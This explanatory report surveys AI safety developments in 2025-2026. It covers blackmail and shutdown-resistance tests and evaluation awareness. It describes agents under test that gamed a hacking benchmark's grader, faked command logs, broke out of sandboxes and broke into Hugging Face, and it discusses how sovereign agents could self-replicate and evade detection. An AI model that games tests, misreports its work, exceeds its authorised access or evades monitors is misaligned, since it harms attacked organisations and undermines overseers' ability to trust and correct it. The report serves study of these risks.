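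The models may also have been playing a part. The scenario combined an affair, a deadline that same afternoon and a single incriminating email, much like a thriller, and models trained on many thrillers can predict how such plots continue. Tangermann reports in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble* that Anthropic itself has suggested that earlier versions of Claude recognised the tests as fiction and "played along". However, the blackmail rate was 55.1 percent when the model took the scenario to be real and 6.5 percent when it took it for a test, whereas a model that was acting should have been more willing to commit blackmail in a test. Even a model that is playing a part can do harm if it has a working email account.

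The most likely explanation for the maths test results is a strong habit of completing tasks combined with ambiguous instructions. The blackmail results don't yet have a settled explanation. They would be easier to interpret if researchers repeated the experiments with no assigned goal, no hint about the long term and an ethical alternative to blackmail.

### Resistance nobody intended

Developers may also accidentally train a model to resist shutdown. Training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on another, and the people choosing the data may see no connection between the two. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case at Anthropic in which data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest. Researchers knew of only a few dozen such datasets, so Ye and colleagues built a system to search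 for more.

The researchers chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Their system generated sets of about 150 questions and answers, trained a small open model on each set, and checked whether the target behaviour had become more common. It favoured sets that looked like ordinary training material and whose effects other AI models failed to predict. The search produced 6,575 datasets that made their target behaviour more common. When the researchers used these datasets to train five other models, up to eight times larger, 72 percent of the datasets had a similar effect on all five.

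People were poor at predicting the effects. In a study of 64 of the datasets, 21 machine-learning researchers tried to name a behaviour that the data would encourage. They succeeded in 63 percent of trials, when guessing would have scored 50 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 86 percent. In 57 percent of trials, it picked the behaviour that the dataset was meant to encourage. In the rest, it usually picked resisting shutdown, which was often also correct because 67 percent of the 64 datasets encouraged it. Only eight were meant to, so at least 35 or so others encouraged it unintentionally.

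Before training, the small model often answered questions about its own shutdown with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. Ye and colleagues believe that training on the datasets from their search made it more willing to engage with these questions, and some of its replies then met the criteria for resistance. The result therefore need not mean that almost any training gives models a drive for self-preservation. The tests also consisted of single replies, so they show only that the model wrote that it would rather stay on, not that it took any action to do so.

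The increases were often modest, and some vanished when the researchers repeated the training. Still, a developer can't rely on reading the training data to rule out such an effect. The finished model has to be tested, but it may detect that it is being tested.

### When a model notices the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually detect it by reading the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, made the problem widely known. According to Tangermann, Anthropic found that the model recognised many of its alignment tests as tests and "would generally behave unusually well" afterwards. In one exchange, it told the tester that it thought it was being tested and would prefer them both to be honest about it.

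In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, reported that training OpenAI models to stop breaking rules covertly had reduced o3's rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models also became more likely to mention that they might be in a test. In one experimental training run, the rate of this evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. When the researchers removed such remarks from the chain of thought, covert rule-breaking increased, so some of the improvement depended on the model recognising the test.

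A model can also detect that it is being tested without mentioning it in its output. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model, by examining its internal activity as well as its text. According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested appeared in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested, the model behaved slightly worse. The same intervention produced a larger rise in deception in Claude Opus 4.7.

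In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor on most measures of alignment, but also remarked far more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being tested as significant and said the model did not always put it into words.

The issue was most acute with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples when the model reasoned at length, according to Forkast, a trade publication. The newsletter Transformer notes that the true rate may be higher, because Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6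 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

If a model often recognises tests, it can misbehave far more often in runs it takes for real than its overall test results suggest. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and testers see it misbehave in 1 percent of all runs. If it recognises 41 percent of the tests, it misbehaves in 0.01 ÷ 0.59, or about 1.7 percent, of the runs it takes for real. If it recognises 95 percent, it misbehaves in 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 20 percent, of those runs. Testers can't distinguish these cases unless they know how often the model recognised the test, and a chain of thought that leaves things out gives them only a lower limit on that rate.

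Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in real use. A model that takes a strange scenario for a game may do something that it would not do to a real person, which would mean that the blackmail rates of 2025 exaggerated the danger. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives some evidence of this effect. Models that often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which was the opposite of what OpenAI had expected. OpenAI suggests that this is partly because of what a model thinks the test is for. For instance, a model that believes the testers want to see whether it can get past an obstacle might treat a warning as part of the puzzle.

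The tests were still useful for comparing models, because those that scored better also tended to do better in real use. It is therefore reasonable to trust the ranking of models more than the rates themselves. A laboratory rate such as 96 percent or 0.4 percent is not a reliable estimate of the rate in real use.

### The models of late 2026

In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with stricter safeguards in Fable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. The company also says that both versions voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

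The most striking improvement was in how well the models obeyed limits in general. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

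Claude Opus 5.5 broke the limits in 3.3 percent of scenarios, almost the same rate as the newest model, although it voiced suspicion less often. This makes it less convincing that the newest model's result came entirely from recognising the test. Training probably did change how these models treat a barrier, but the sandbox can't show whether they would also respect a real one when a week's work depended on getting past it.

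Zvi Mowshowitz, who is usually quick to criticise such documents, tentatively agrees with the low rating. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he notes that the model is better than its predecessors at acting covertly, though Anthropic judges the improvement too small to undermine its case for safety. He worries that each new assessment lists only what has changed since the last. With releases this frequent, a developer could explain away a series of small changes and keep using an argument that no longer holds.

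OpenAI's newest results are less encouraging. They appear in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, and Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

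Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI is losing ground because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so an unchanged score would hide a worse model. He also suspects that the new Astra did poorly on some of the biology tests because it recognised them and deliberately underperformed. That is a guess, and outside evaluators reached mixed results on the same abilities. The finding about monitors, however, does not rest on guesswork. Developers learn most of what they know about evaluation awareness from chain-of-thought monitoring, and they also rely on it to catch a model that is working around its operators. Mowshowitz says monitors with access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

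## Have AI agents escaped control, and could they survive on their own?

AI agents have already attacked real organisations that nobody told them to attack. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers the whole time, so OpenAI could have switched them off, but the company took nine days to realise they were responsible. Surviving without a developer's computers would be much harder, and the July agents didn't try.

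### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to exploit that flaw to get a "flag", a secret string that proves the attack worked. Many of the tasks appear to be impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 198 of them have never been solved by any model.

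The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they shared an internal store of software packages. OpenAI ran them without the filters that block hacking requests in its public products, to see the most its models could do. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

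The behaviour had started two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent in a training run needed online files it couldn't open to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to reach the internet through the package store, but failed. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had got onto the internet, and around then an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet use.

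On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. A security alert the next day led staff to that run, but the on-call team said they didn't need to stop it. The agents generated so much traffic that the store crashed on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the break-in, replaced the store and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't realized that agents were using the store to communicate.

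Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an agent that concluded on 8 July that its task was impossible and posted a request for help in the new store. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They set up mailboxes, assigned each other work and vetoed each other's plans. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

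Within hours, the agents also worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which gave them the right answer to every task. They had read the paper describing the benchmark and inferred from it that a grader would examine the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, so they spent the following days trying to fool that grader. OpenAI's scorer made no such check and would have given them full marks for submitting the answers.

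This search led them to Hugging Face to look for records of earlier test runs that would show how the scoring worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. On 11 July, agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds of others left their tasks to join them. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's live system to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

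The attack faded early on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Nine days to identify the attacker

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI, a customer, contacted it the next day to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI's staff to another ExploitGym run. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI found out that it was the attacker.

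OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. That was 23 days after the alert that its staff had decided didn't justify stopping the run, and nearly eight weeks after a team first noticed agents leaving notes. The reassurance that people can always unplug a computer assumes that somebody knows there is a reason to. OpenAI could have stopped the run at any point, but it didn't know that it needed to. This seems a more serious weakness than any particular flaw in its software, because a patch doesn't fix it.

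### What the agents were after

Investigators infer an agent's motives from its chain of thought. When they report that an agent wanted something, they mean it wrote plans to get that thing and acted on them.

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
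|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysts assigned each agent one main motive. For about 60 percent of agents it was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 percent it was to get solutions or records. None of the categories was about avoiding shutdown.

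OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more. It describes the attack as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as its designers intended. But an agent that already had the flag and believed its task was impossible had little use for a solution. It needed a convincing cover story, so it had to know what the grader would look at. The two accounts agree on the main point, that the agents were pursuing a passing score.

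People at Hugging Face, the target of the attack, reached a similar view. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He said it was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

The figures on motive are rough because the analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators had no time to check the copies' classifications carefully. Wijk and colleagues also found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, which could make the motives look more innocent than they were. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, and the questions it agreed with the investigators didn't include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Still, the agents' actions fit the explanation.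 They built tools for faking the record of their own commands, and planted scripts that would report back on the scorer after an agent had finished.

### Agents that ended their own runs

The planted scripts could make an agent fail its task, and some of the other experiments could crash it permanently. Agents ran them anyway to get information for the other agents. In one early case, an agent with little of its computing budget left offered to test a way of resetting its environment. It said it would report back but sent no further messages, and the other agents warned each other not to repeat the test.

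Volunteers were usually agents with little left to gain. Many had already seen their flag by illegitimate means and believed the grader would fail them whatever they did. One such agent hesitated to end its run early because it had a very large budget remaining. It gave in after others pressed it, writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that invented the reporting scripts, however, removed its own script shortly before submitting because it judged that the risk to its score outweighed the value of the information.

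This is hard to reconcile with a general drive to stay alive. The agents protected their chance of passing, and once they thought they had lost it, they treated their continued running as expendable. The instrumental argument predicts this for a system whose goal ends with its task. The July events don't show whether an agent that could still pass would have resisted being stopped, because nobody at OpenAI tried to stop the agents during the attack. When Hugging Face cancelled their credentials, some agents just told the board that their access was gone, or waited for it to return.

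War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* describes the self-sacrifice as the most unsettling part of the incident, though it warns against reading loyalty or fear of death into it. The concern is that ending one agent can help the wider network survive. The evidence supports a narrower claim. The agents were working on a shared project to pass some tests, and that project continued after individual agents ended. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a bigger budget. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator control. A defender who removes the agents but leaves behind what they have stolen and built may face the same intrusion again.

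### Knowing that it was wrong

Many agents in the July attack wrote that Hugging Face was off limits, so the attack isn't explained by the fact that models sometimes treat a barrier in a test as part of the puzzle. One agent carried on after reasoning, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

A few agents did hold back. One refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The agent that vetoed it was apparently the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials. Training seems to have made these agents cautious in familiar situations,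 such as a suspicious email, without giving them a general refusal to break into a company.

No agent tried to alert a human, and in roughly 1,300 transcripts Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. The agents put much effort into deceiving automated graders and getting past automated security checks, but rarely wrote about hiding from people. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked commands or outputs, all apparently small trials. Investigators read the transcripts to learn what agents did, so a trick that agents developed to fool a grader could also mislead a person, whether or not any agent meant it to.

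### Tests, mistakes and normal use

OpenAI argues that the attack required a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that seldom give up, and messages that drew other agents in. Its data support the part about impossible tasks. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of ExploitGym but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

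After the attack, OpenAI repeated the hacking tests using the software and standing instructions of Codex, its coding product. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1 percent of its previous level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs OpenAI checked. This is good news for customers, but OpenAI made the measurements itself, on a test it devised after the attack.

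The findings about the model itself are less comforting. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, because it sometimes earned a reward. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company regards the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Codex's instructions seem to suppress the tendency without removing it. Developers first run their newest and least understood models in research settings, where those instructions are often missing. Impossible tasks also occur outside hacking tests. This sequence of events began with a spreadsheet and some files that wouldn't open, which could happen in any office.

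Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also disclosed that agents had got past their limits during cybersecurity tests and attacked real organisations, according to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that a malicious software package from Claude Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Much of the fault in a misconfigured test may lie with the people who set it up, because an agent ordered to attack can do real damage if it is given a route to a real target, even if it has no tendency to exceed its orders.

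In July, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access for a hacking challenge, with some of the developers' safeguards switched off. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real projects or people, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 percent). In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The 8 percent figure doesn't estimate how often commercial products misbehave, because customers don't normally use them with the safeguards off.

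The institute later ran a full simulation, in which no real system was at risk. The Next Web reported in September that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, without OpenAI's hacking filters, completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs. Such an attack tampers with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for it, and the targets were outside the task. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent. These figures count completed attacks, so Astra's higher rate may reflect greater hacking skill rather than a greater inclination to attack, though either would increase the danger to potential victims.

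Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Shelving it was an expensive decision, which suggests that the company didn't see the July attack as a one-off that better network security would prevent from happening again. In Anthropic's tests, its later models broke the limits of a weakened sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 had. This suggests that training can reduce the problem, but neither company has shown that it has solved it.

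### From persistent to sovereign

Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that although the July agents reached the internet, the model's weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware. One would expect a system trying to survive to copy its weights or look for other computers to run them on, but the agents did neither. As a last resort, somebody could have cut the power to the machines.

In November 2026, Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed calling the agents that escaped their limits over the summer "persistent" and reserving "sovereign" for agents that pursue their own survival independently of human oversight. A sovereign agent could obtain computing power, copy itself across networks and resist attempts to shut it down. According to Digi24, Hayum thinks an agent could become sovereign through an explicit instruction to survive, through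 instrumental reasoning, or because somebody gave it a task so long or difficult that it never ends.

There is already demand for such agents. The report cites Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, whose developers claimed to have built an AI that could support itself financially, reproduce and evolve without people. Hayum notes that agents had limited abilities at the time but have improved considerably since. He warns that if sovereign agents built resilient, decentralised and untraceable infrastructure, there would be no way left to stop them.

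That conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on the condition. An agent that runs on rented computers has to pay someone, send data over someone's network and occupy someone's machines, all of which leave traces. The main dispute is whether it could evade detection for long.

### What survival would take

An independent agent would first need a model to run on. Many agents work by sending requests to a company's model over the internet. Such an agent stops when the company closes the account, even if it has made many copies of its instructions. To avoid this, it would have to steal the model's weights or switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Stealing a leading model's weights means getting a very large amount of data past the developer's security. Switching to an open-weight model is far easier but may make the agent less capable.

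The agent would then need an income. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* describes a March 2026 paper by researchers at the National University of Singapore and Berkeley that sets four requirements for an agent to sustain itself. It must earn revenue, hold the money in a wallet whose keys it controls, buy its own computing power, and replicate. The July agents met none of these requirements. They used other people's machines, but never paid for the computing power themselves.

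ITWeb argues that AI agents could survive on their own by obtaining what already exists, without further research, since systems for machine payments exist, agents have earned money from online work, and no central authority can switch off a cryptographic wallet. This is persuasive for each requirement separately, but less so for meeting all of them month after month while police, cloud providers and banks try to interfere, for instance by closing the agent's accounts.

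RepliBench, which the AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests some of the skills an AI agent would need to survive on its own: getting resources, copying out a model's weights, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping them running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks (86 tasks in total), and on 9 groups in their hardest versions. But a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, so a model with a success rate of about 7 percent on each independent attempt at a task would have a 50 percent chance of solving it by this measure. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with the identity checks that financial and cloud companies use, and with keeping copies running reliably.

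Success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5 percent in 2023 to over 60 percent in 2025. The institute cautioned that its tests were simpler than real conditions. This matters partly because an agent has to get through every stage. If it had a 60 percent chance at each of RepliBench's four stages, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time. It could easily retry some stages, such as renting a computer, but a failed attempt to steal weights might alert the developer. The tests predate the models that broke into Hugging Face, so they probably understate what agents can now do.

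It is harder for AI agents to keep running on new computers than to get onto them. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent earn enough to add 10 percent to their number each week, while defenders find and remove 20 percent. The population shrinks by a tenth every week, leaving about four copies after a year. If the agents instead added 20 percent and defenders removed 10 percent, there would be about 142,000. Defenders therefore need to remove copies faster than the agents can pay for new ones, which doesn't require a single switch that turns everything off. They also need to keep doing so, because a few surviving copies could multiply again if removals slowed.

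Concealment affects both rates, because a copy that stays quiet is harder to find but also earns less and does less harm. The July agents crashed the package store once and set off several alarms, yet they went unidentified for days because nobody connected the signals. An agent that was trying to hide would presumably go undetected for longer, but it would no longer have the free computing power and the thousands of other agents that OpenAI had unintentionally supplied.

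Upkeep gets less attention than theft or hacking but may be the bigger obstacle. Software breaks, prices change, providers close accounts and defenders patch the flaws that an intruder relies on. Security researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. Such systems would need to set up, maintain and expand an operation as well as break in. Over several days in July, the agents showed great skill at breaking in and considerable skill at organising themselves, but they did so on machines that OpenAI maintained. Nobody has yet documented an agent that maintained everything itself for months.

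### Who would release one

An agent that can sustain itself need not be hostile. Hyperdimensional treats being sovereign and being rogue as related but separate properties, and expects some sovereign agents to support themselves by selling services to people. Hayum's warning about attacks on civilians, critical infrastructure and national security systems applies to sovereign agents that turn malicious. His eight recommendations include asking developers and government agencies to test for this kind of behaviour, building secure environments to study it, and setting up a group of public bodies and private companies. He also wants the United States to limit how much sovereign agents could do if prevention fails.

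The first agent to last on its own will more likely have been released on purpose than have escaped. An escaping agent has to acquire a model, money and computers while its developer is looking for it. A person can provide all three at the start, choose an open-weight model that no company can withdraw, and tell the agent to keep itself running. Conway's developers advertised something close to this as a product. Governments and criminals have a different reason to want such an agent, since an attack that runs without human direction is harder to trace and doesn't stop when the police arrest somebody.

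## How much do AI systems add to cyberattacks?

AI lets attackers work faster and go after many more targets than they could by hand. But in most of the cases that officials have described, the attackers used familiar techniques against neglected systems. Nobody knows which of those break-ins would have happened without AI, so it is hard to say how much damage it has added. Laboratory tests avoid that problem by measuring what a model can do alone, but they leave out the defenders who would try to stop it.

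### What AI changes at each stage

An intrusion usually goes through several stages. Attackers look for systems they can reach from the internet and check them for weaknesses. They break into one using a software flaw, a stolen password or a trick played on an employee. They then expand their access from an ordinary user's to an administrator's, move to other machines on the network, and carry out their goal, such as copying data, demanding a ransom or breaking something. Much of the work along the way is tedious, because somebody has to read what a scanning tool has found, decide what to try, and try something else when that fails.

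AI helps attackers search for targets mainly by lowering the cost. An attack makes financial sense when the chance of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost. Suppose breaking into a small firm would earn a criminal €5,000 and an attempt has a 5 percent chance of working, which makes each attempt worth €250 on average. The firm isn't worth attacking if an attempt takes €1,000 of skilled work, but it is if software can do the same work for €20, even though the firm's security is no worse.

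This may be why the FBI found that ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, was particularly effective against systems that get little attention. Obscurity used to protect these systems a little. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* identifies them as supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, and old services that companies have kept running.

AI speeds up attackers once they are inside. The FBI said that in some ARTEX intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Defenders already had little time. The software company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

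The effect on skill is less clear. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, said on 30 November that such tools change only the speed and scale of attacks, not the techniques attackers use or the flaws they target. Both statements can be true, because a tool can let beginners use experts' existing methods without inventing new ones. But the ARTEX users investigators have publicly described are mostly espionage groups and organised criminals, so those cases are better evidence about speed and scale than about beginners.

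### What the laboratory tests measure

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, which resemble the ExploitGym tasks. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

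Each of these challenges tests one skill, but a real attack involves dozens of steps in sequence. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A model has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

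Ten attempts are too few to establish that the later version was twice as good. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit a result reasonably well. This range is about 7 to 65 percent for 3 successes out of 10, and about 26 to 88 percent for 6 out of 10. In the first case, a model with a 7 percent success rate would finish 3 or more times out of ten only about 2.5 percent of the time, and a model with a 65 percent success rate would finish 3 or fewer times equally rarely.

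Overlapping intervals don't by themselves rule out a real difference, so the two results need a direct comparison. The versions finished nine times in 20 attempts. If they were equally good, chance alone would divide the nine finishes at least as unevenly as 6 and 3 about 37 percent of the time, which is far too often to call the difference an improvement.

Results on AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", are some further evidence that the later version was better. This network focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete it and got stuck in the office systems before reaching those computers. The later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the first version also had ten attempts, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in five. Together, the two results make an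 improvement likely but don't prove it.

The exact success rate may matter less to a potential victim than how often the attacker can try. A model with a 30 percent chance of completing an attack has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. If its chance per attempt is only 7 percent, it still has a 30 percent chance of succeeding at least once. However, a real attacker might not get five independent attempts, because the first could alert the target.

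AISI's simulated networks don't test whether a model can avoid detection. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The networks are also small, and the model starts with access to them, so the test doesn't cover the break-in. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. The FBI's description of ARTEX suggests that alerts may protect defenders less than one might hope. The tool generates traffic that can trigger alerts, but it often achieves its objective before defenders coordinate a response.

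### How fast the skills are improving

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own, measured by the time they would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow nearly sixfold each year, rather than a little under threefold.

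Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that AISI rated at eight hours or longer, on every attempt. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings, or 23 months at the February rate, but Mythos Preview came out about half a year after Sonnet 4.5. This comparison probably exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best hacking model at the time. AISI says it can't tell whether the two newer models are a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

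The estimates have other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Six long tasks is a very small sample, and a different six might have favoured people more. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, because without the limit models succeed too often for it to calculate a length. The limit means the estimates understate what current models can do. But the February estimate didn't depend on any particular model, since leaving out any one of them still gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's figures for general programming tasks imply a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months.

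None of this shows how quickly real attacks will become more harmful. A model that can do twelve hours of hacking may still be stopped by a unique password or a properly configured firewall.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sorts its models by how much harm they could help someone do, and uses the rating to decide what safeguards they need. A High model could strengthen existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open up new ones. For hacking, a model meets OpenAI's description of High if it can write working zero-day exploits that attack well-defended systems remotely, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists.

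A model reaches Critical if it can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits across many well-protected, important systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general aim. Critical differs from High mainly in how little a person has to contribute.

OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber capability in February 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company couldn't rule out that Astra, the model it later sold as GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, the company had decided that Astra met the definition of Critical.

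OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because its training data might have included information about those flaws, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, all disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test as well, and used two zero-days it had not been told about. In a separate assessment led by experts, it found flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that opening a web page file let the attacker run commands on the computer. It also found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

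These results support the first route to Critical better than the second. They also come mostly from one browser and one operating system, whereas the definition refers to "many" systems, so the classification involved some judgement. OpenAI delayed the release and added safeguards because of the classification, so it had a reason not to exaggerate, though a reputation for powerful models also attracts customers. OpenAI applies these levels to itself, and they are separate from the threshold that US agencies apply under the executive order of 2 June 2026.

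Irregular, an outside firm that worked with OpenAI on the testing, also saw a large improvement. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38 percent), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent). Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. Well-built systems therefore still offer some protection, even against a model rated "Critical."

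### What people have done with it

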